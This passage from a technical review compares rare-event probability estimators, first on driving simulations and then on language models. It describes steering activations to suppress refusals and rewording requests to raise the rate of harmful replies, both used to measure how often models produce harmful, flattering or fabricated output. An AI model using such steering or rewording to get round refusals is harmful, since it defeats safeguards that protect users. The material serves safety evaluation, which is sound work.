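| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Plain sampling, 250 runs | Fixed proposal | Cross-entropy proposal |
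|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Preserve traffic flow | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Do not outpace traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both importance samplers failed badly. The fixed proposal shows how weights collapse over time. With three obstacles and 40 steps, the lidar has 120 chances to miss an obstacle. If the true detection rate is 90% and the proposal uses 50%, each chance multiplies the mean squared weight by 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64, and 120 of them multiply it by about 6 × 10²⁵. A long simulation is therefore high-dimensional even if only a few numbers are random at each step.

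On the traffic-flow rule, the cross-entropy proposal produced more failures from round to round, while the estimated probability of failure fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that the proposal moved toward a small set of unlikely failures. On the fourth rule, the proposal stopped improving after about six rounds without producing a failure, and more rounds did not help. The settings may partly explain these results, since each round trained a neural network on only the 25 best runs.

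Splitting does well on the first three rules and poorly on the fourth, where its estimate is about seven times the reference. The reference corresponds to only about five failures in 100,000 runs, so its error is about 45%, which is too small to explain the gap. The reported spread of the estimate is 1.8 × 10⁻³, or five times the average. Five repetitions cannot produce that, because the standard deviation of five positive numbers is at most 2.2 times their average. The table must contain a mistake or use another measure of spread.

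It is also unclear whether splitting was more efficient than plain sampling. Each level discards 25 of 250 runs and multiplies the estimated probability by 0.9, so reaching 2 × 10⁻³ takes about 59 levels and nearly 1,500 partial runs on top of the first 250. Plain sampling used only 250 runs. On the safe-distance rule, where plain sampling did find failures, its estimates varied less than those from splitting. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the methods did not use equal effort and plan to compare them on a fixed budget.

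The method was sensitive to the number of runs discarded. On the rarest violation, discarding too few or too many often led to levels at which every run had the same score, and splitting can't continue when no run is better than another. The tests also covered only one traffic scene, with fixed starting positions and no randomness in how the other vehicles behave.

### Proposals that follow the state

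Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, agree that existing importance sampling does not scale to large state spaces and long horizons. They draw the noise at each step from a proposal distribution that depends on the current state. This distribution can stay almost the same as the original noise distribution while the car is in no danger, so fewer steps add to the spread of the weights. They fit the proposal by minimizing the relative entropy from a smoothed version of the ideal proposal, much as the improved cross-entropy method does.

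*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) avoids the problem by changing only the starting conditions. It trains a model to predict f(x), the chance that an agent fails from starting condition x, and samples starting conditions with density proportional to

√f(x) · (true density of x)

The square root appears because the outcome is still random once x is fixed. Sampling in proportion to f(x) itself would be ideal for producing failures, but it would too rarely sample conditions where failure is unlikely but possible, and those would then carry large weights. With the square root, a condition with a 1% chance of failure is oversampled 100 times as much as one with a chance of 10⁻⁶, instead of 10,000 times.

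Sampling from this proposal takes no simulations, because the method draws x from the true distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x), which requires only the model's prediction. Noise during the run is still drawn from its true distribution, so it doesn't affect the weights. As with every learned proposal, the danger is a failure to which the model assigns a probability near zero. Raising f to a power other than ½ gives some protection against prediction errors.

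Corso and colleagues note that researchers have also used the cross-entropy method for aircraft collision avoidance.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, combined sequential Monte Carlo with normalizing flows. Their method moves a population through a series of densities proportional to

h(x) = (true density of x) · exp(β · min(s(x), 0))

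where s is the score. With β = 0 this is the true distribution. As β grows, safe inputs count for less and less, until only failures remain. A Hamiltonian kernel uses the gradient of the score to move the samples.

The failure probability is again a product of ratios, one for each stage. Splitting estimates each ratio from a single population. Bridge sampling uses the populations on both sides:

ratio = (average of √(h_new/h_old) over the old samples) / (average of √(h_old/h_new) over the new samples)

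This works well when the two distributions overlap. To increase the overlap, the method trains a normalizing flow at each stage to map the samples to something close to a standard Gaussian. The kernel also moves in this space, where narrow or curved regions become easier to cross. Training the flow takes no extra simulations.

Sinha and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling, splitting, and their own method without the flow. They did not test the cross-entropy method or any other fitted proposal. They gave every method the same budget, between 71,000 and 111,000 simulations per run, and repeated each run ten times. The table gives the square root of the relative mean squared error, with two ideal formulas for comparison.

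| Problem | d | p | Plain sampling, formula | Splitting, ideal formula | Splitting, observed | Bridge without flow | Bridge with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test function | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 158% | 12% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 79% | 11% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 69% | 12% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 24% | 11% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
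| Racing, first agent | 24 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 66% | 12% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing, second agent | 24 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 102% | 12% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The rockets have to land within 15 meters of the center of a pad, and their 100 inputs describe gusts of wind. Splitting came close to its ideal error on one rocket and had about one and a half times the ideal error on the other. On the mountain car, which has only two inputs, its error was more than six times the ideal. The number of inputs doesn't explain the larger error. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to the mountain car's extremely irregular and strongly curved failure region.

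In the mountain car problem, a neural network has to drive a car out of a valley. Other researchers had formally verified the network for cars that start at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the network failed about once in 60,000 runs.

In the racing problem, the 24 inputs shape the track. The two agents have almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but the first is about 2.6 times as likely to perform disastrously. Neither plain sampling nor splitting could reliably detect this difference with the available budget. The two racing rows include only the variance because the reference values are uncertain.

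Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error on all six problems. Part of its lead over splitting comes from the settings used for splitting. Sinha and colleagues took 10 kernel steps at each level and discarded a tenth of the samples, citing Webb and colleagues for that fraction. But Webb and colleagues discarded nine tenths and used between 100 and 2,000 steps. They also found that keeping more samples requires more steps. Better settings might have helped splitting on the mountain car and the racing tracks, where its copies evidently moved too little.

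The way calls are counted also favors the gradient methods. Sinha and colleagues count a simulation that returns both the score and its gradient as one call, whereas Tit and colleagues count the gradient alone as two. This makes no difference for the racing agents, because their simulator provides no gradients and the method gets them from a fitted approximation. Each squared error comes from ten repetitions and is uncertain by about 45%, so the small lead on the second rocket could be due to chance. The larger gaps on the mountain car and the racing tracks are more convincing.

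### Direct and indirect comparisons

Of these studies, only the one by Innes and Ramamoorthy tests splitting and a cross-entropy proposal on the same system. In that study, one neural proposal, with few training runs per round, failed on a simulation with 40 dependent steps. The study does not test the Gaussian proposals with reduced dimension that did well on engineering problems.

Both Tit and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues also compare random-walk kernels directly with gradient kernels, but within one family of methods. Tit and Furon compare importance samplers with one another and with FORM and SORM. Other importance sampling studies measured their savings against plain sampling. These include *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the upper-bound method Deep-PrAE, and the driving tests of Deep IS.

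We therefore have to infer across papers whether splitting or importance sampling needs fewer calls on an image classifier. Papers on both methods use MNIST and CIFAR-10, but each failure probability is specific to one network, one image and one noise level, and these differ from paper to paper. A small change in the noise can alter the probability by orders of magnitude. A direct test would run importance sampling with an attack-based proposal and a gradient-based splitting method on the same noisy images, count the attack and the gradients as calls, and use noise levels at which plain sampling can still provide a reference estimate.

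## What do tests on language models show?

Researchers have checked estimates for language models at probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, but only on very small models with one-token outputs. In the one direct comparison on these models, splitting had smaller errors than importance sampling. On full-size models, splitting and importance sampling have each worked on a different kind of problem, and researchers have checked those estimates only down to about 10⁻⁴.

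### Sequences of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It then either picks the token with the highest logit or draws one at random, with higher-logit tokens more likely to be drawn.

The failure probability p depends on what is random. If the prompt is random and the model always takes the top token, p is the share of prompts that lead to failure. If the prompt is fixed and the reply is random, p is the chance that this prompt leads to failure. A model can have a tiny p in the first sense and a large p in the second for certain prompts.

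Importance sampling carries over directly, because the probability of a sequence is a product of token probabilities. The weight is a product too, with one factor for each token:

w(x) = (p₁/q₁) · (p₂/q₂) · … · (p_k/q_k)

Here pᵢ is the true probability of the i-th token given the ones before it, and qᵢ is its probability under the proposal. The weights therefore collapse for long sequences, as they do for images with many pixels. If each token multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.05, a 33-token prompt multiplies it by about 5 and a 200-token reply by about 17,000.

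Splitting has a different problem because its kernel needs small moves, which are hard to make in text. A Gaussian input can change slightly, but tokens are discrete, and replacing one can change the whole reply. Methods that need small moves therefore make them outside the text.

### Importance sampling over prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the problem that later work builds on. They used three transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Their eight prompt distributions include hexadecimal strings, Python code and English words. Each prompt has 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently. A failure occurs when the model gives a chosen target token the highest logit.

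The researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution to get reference values. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 calls. Plain sampling with that many calls would almost always return zero.

Their first importance sampler keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities:

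qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

sᵢ(x) estimates how much token x at position i would raise the target's logit, and a smaller T makes the shift stronger. The estimate comes from gradients averaged over prompts from the current proposal. The method runs 256 rounds of 256 prompts and updates the proposal after each round. Unlike the cross-entropy method, it can improve the proposal before any sampled prompt produces a failure. But it adds up the effects of separate tokens, so it can miss a failure that depends on a particular combination of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end.

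The second sampler accounts for combinations of tokens by using a proposal proportional to p(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit for the whole prompt. It can't draw from this proposal directly, so it runs a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time, using gradients to suggest the replacement. The importance weights contain an unknown constant, which the method estimates from the same samples.

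Both samplers have to find prompts that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton also wanted methods that work when nobody can find such a prompt. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random.

Their main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the 512 activations (numbers the model computes internally) just before the logits for each of 65,536 random prompts. It transforms the activations to be uncorrelated with variance 1, then splits each set into a part along one direction and a remainder. Combining every part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion artificial samples, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target token. The direction points to the nearest activations that produce the target,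 which would be the most probable failure point if the activations were Gaussian.

If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the failure, QLD needs only about 1/√p samples, or 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. But uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Wu and Hilton found that QLD stopped improving with more samples while it was still worse than the importance samplers, so its main error comes from assuming independence.

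The table converts their average squared errors on a log scale into factors. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of 5.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian fit to the gap between logits | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
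| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD on every model. The independent-token version got worse as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. None of the methods was precise. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate x with the formula axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c using the known probabilities of other target tokens. A user with a real problem would not have those probabilities, so the reported errors understate the errors to expect in practice.

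### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the same models, prompts and probability range. Each sample is a set of 512 activations from the end of the network, rescaled as in QLD. The score is the target's logit minus the largest other logit.

The kernel has to preserve the distribution of the activations, which has no formula. Parulekar and Liu replace it with an approximation π, in which each rescaled activation independently follows a Student-t distribution. This resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. From activations u, the kernel proposes

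u′ = u + h · ∇log π(u) + √(2h) · ξ

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and h sets the step size. It then applies a density test and the usual level test.

The gradient here is of the fitted density, so it pulls samples back toward typical activations. It doesn't point toward the target token, because it isn't the gradient of the score. If π were Gaussian, the proposal would be (1 − h)u + √(2h)ξ, which for small h is nearly the move that stays on the thin shell. The gradient still helped in tuning runs, where the best random-walk kernel had about twice the loss of the best gradient kernel, despite taking twice as many steps.

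Each run uses 2,000 samples, keeps 40% of them at each level and takes 900 kernel steps per level. At p = 10⁻⁹, a run takes about 23 levels and 41 million score evaluations. Each evaluation needs only the last part of the network, and the 65,536 full model calls are shared across all the target tokens. Even so, the method took three to seven times as long per target as the importance samplers, and 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

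The ideal formula gives a random error of only about 13% for such a run. In five repeated runs per token, the estimates stayed close together, with a typical spread of at most a factor of 1.26. But the errors for different target tokens varied by factors of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the prompts, so repeating the run would reveal almost none of the error.

Parulekar and Liu attribute the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution because the chains appeared to mix well. In a test on hexadecimal prompts, 11 of 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a Gaussian fit, compared with one with the default Student-t and none with heavier tails. However, their algorithm keeps the scale of the Student-t at 1, so heavier tails also raise its variance, from 1 for the Gaussian to 1.67 for the default. The wider spread may account for part of the improvement.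 The method can also reach activations that no real prompt produces, and it still counts them as failures.

### Scoring estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu also changed the evaluation. They dropped the formula fitted to known probabilities and scored the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

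The small constant ε prevents an infinite loss at zero. With α = 1.5, the loss is nearly the same for an estimate m times too high as for one m times too low. It is about 3 when m = 10 and 16 when m = 100. With α = 2, underestimates give a larger loss than overestimates by the same factor. Apart from ε, the α = 2 loss is the one Wu and Hilton mainly used. Their loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

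| Average loss | Importance sampling, independent tokens | Importance sampling, Markov chain | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 1.5** | | | | |
| 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| **α = 2** | | | | |
| 1 layer | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

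Splitting beat both importance samplers on every model under both settings. The importance samplers often found no failing prompt for the rarest targets and returned zero. In Wu and Hilton's evaluation, the constant b had turned those zeros into reasonable guesses. This probably explains much of why the importance samplers now rank below QLD. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

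Whether splitting or QLD does better depends on α. QLD usually overestimates, which adds little to the loss when the loss mainly penalizes underestimates. The near tie on the two-layer model is due entirely to the hexadecimal prompts. Without them, splitting averages 19 and QLD averages 52. QLD did better on the two larger models for targets with p above about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

A method would have an average loss of 17 at α = 1.5 if every estimate were off by a factor of about 110, but a few much larger errors can produce the same average. The averages also depend on the choice of ε. For the rarest targets, which appeared 5 to 19 times in the reference runs, a method that always returned zero would have a loss between about 30 and 70. Splitting's loss for those targets was about 18, while QLD's was between 95 and 139, so by this measure QLD did worse than always returning zero.

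### Sampling replies from a steered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a fixed prompt produces a harmful reply. They tested five open-weight chat models on 313 harmful requests and used a second model to judge harm. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its top token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

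Their proposal is an altered copy of the model being tested. They find a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and remove part of it while the model writes. This technique, called activation steering, makes the model less likely to refuse. Three settings control the proposal:

- the steering strength, which is the share of that direction they remove
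- the switch point, the number of tokens after which the original model takes over
- the mixing weight α, the share of each token's probability that comes from the original model

Switching back to the original model after the first few tokens limits weight collapse, because every later factor in the weight is 1. This resembles leaving unimportant directions unchanged in a Gaussian proposal. The approach suits estimating the rate of harmful replies if the first few words largely decide whether the model refuses. Mixing the original model into the proposal with share α keeps each factor below 1/α, but the factors multiply, so with α = 0.5, 20 steered tokens could still produce a weight of about a million.

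Angell and colleagues choose the settings from a grid of possible values using the cross-entropy method. They draw replies with randomly chosen settings, keep the harmful ones, weight them, and pick the grid point that gives those replies the highest weighted average log-probability. Checking another grid point takes one more pass over the saved replies and no new sampling.

The cross-entropy method is still usable here because it chooses only three numbers. If it had to learn a distribution over 200-token replies with a vocabulary of 48,262, even a separate probability table for each position would mean nearly 10 million entries in total, and text drawn from those tables would be nonsense. The steered model already writes fluent harmful replies, so the search doesn't need rising thresholds either. But the proposal can be no better than the best point on the grid. Angell and colleagues use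 a tenth of the requests to choose one point for all of them.

With 500 to 1,000 replies per request, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples, so the method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This excludes the replies used to choose the settings, which all 313 requests share. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models showed two faults, flattering the user and making up facts, in reply to 20 leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer faults.

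The reference values are themselves estimates, which limits what the match can show. At p = 10⁻³, 10,000 plain samples contain about ten harmful replies, and the 95% interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. At p = 10⁻⁴, they contain about one. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful reply. Among requests with p = 10⁻⁵, about one in ten stays in the comparison, with a reference value at least ten times too high.

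For one request, Angell and colleagues report far smaller estimates, 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Such values could mean that harm is extremely rare, or that the steered model wrote a different kind of harmful reply from the one the original model would most likely give. In the second case the estimate would be far too low, as when a Gaussian proposal misses a failure region.

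Small changes in wording also shifted the probability of a harmful reply by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, then picked the rewrite of each request with the highest estimated risk. They checked these choices by plain sampling on 100 of the requests. When sampled 100 times per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 61% of the chosen rewrites, compared with 11% of the originals.

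They then used the estimates to predict risk on new requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose p is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a p above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of the rewrites, and the predictions fitted the other 70% well. But they divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings, but is weaker evidence that it can do so for new subjects.

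### Splitting with text alone

Many commercial models give users only the text of the reply. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to such models. They start from a vector of 200 standard Gaussian inputs and turn it into a prompt:

1. For each of 40 positions, rotate the vector by a fixed random rotation.
2. Convert the result into a point in the embedding space of a small open model, where each token has its own location.
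3. Take the nearest token at each position and join the tokens into a text.
4. Send the text to the tested model and compute a score from the reply.

The kernel makes small steps possible again by moving the Gaussian vector, using Au and Beck's coordinate-by-coordinate moves. The method uses only the replies of the model being tested. Rounding to the nearest token leaves the score flat in some places and makes it jump in others, so small steps help only if similar prompts tend to get similarly bad replies.

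Eshra and colleagues studied two kinds of failure, replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Reply length is a natural score for the first, and the amount of repetition for the second. With 1,000 samples per level and one tenth of them surviving, every run on ten open-weight models reached failure within four levels. In 16 of 40 cases, failure was so common that 200 plain samples were enough. Phi-4-reasoning exceeded the length limit in all 200.

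They also tested two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For Claude, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token reply at high reasoning effort was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, and the estimated chance of a 6,000-token reply at medium effort was 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. Each estimate took 3,700 calls. With the usual allowance for correlated samples, the lower estimate should have an error of about 35%, and plain sampling would need roughly ten times as many calls to match it. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.31 × 10⁻² with 1,900 calls, and plain sampling would have been about as accurate.

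Those two models sampled their replies at random, while the open-weight models always output the most likely token. Subset simulation still works with random replies if each sample keeps the reply that got it past the level, because the reply's randomness then acts as another input. The resulting p is a probability over both random prompts and random replies.

These probabilities are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the prompts are strings of unrelated tokens. The choice of small model alone changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the chance of an overlong reply was 0.545 when the prompts were produced with its own embeddings and 0.0093 when they were produced with those of Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same prompts, not as failure rates in deployment.

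Replies become longer or more repetitive from one level to the next. The paper presents this as evidence that the levels work, but it has to happen because the kernel rejects any reply below the level. The comparison with plain sampling is a better check. In each of the four cases compared, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval. The paper limits its claims of accuracy to the range those cases cover. It also warns that ties, such as many replies of exactly the same length, can bias the estimates.

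### Access and known values

The table shows what each method needs from the tested model and the lowest probability at which anyone has compared its estimate with a reference value. Such a comparison does not imply that the estimate was accurate.

| Method | Random element | Access to the tested model | Smallest p with a reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Prompt | Logits and gradients | 10⁻⁹ |
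| Wu and Hilton, QLD | Prompt | Final activations and output layer | 10⁻⁹ |
| Parulekar and Liu, splitting | Prompt | Final activations and output layer | 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues, steered replies | Reply | Activations and token probabilities | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Eshra and colleagues, subset simulation | Prompt, plus the reply for commercial models | Text of replies | Above about 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The importance samplers over prompts also need the exact probability of every prompt. This is easy to compute when tokens are independent, but realistic prompts would require a second language model to define the distribution. Splitting in activation space needs only a sample of prompts, because it fits a distribution to the activations they produce.

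Even the reference values at 10⁻⁹ are rough, because 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four failures at that probability, which gives an error of 48%. Computing them was feasible only because the models have at most four layers and the outputs are single tokens. Doing the same for full replies from a large model would require generating and judging billions of long outputs.
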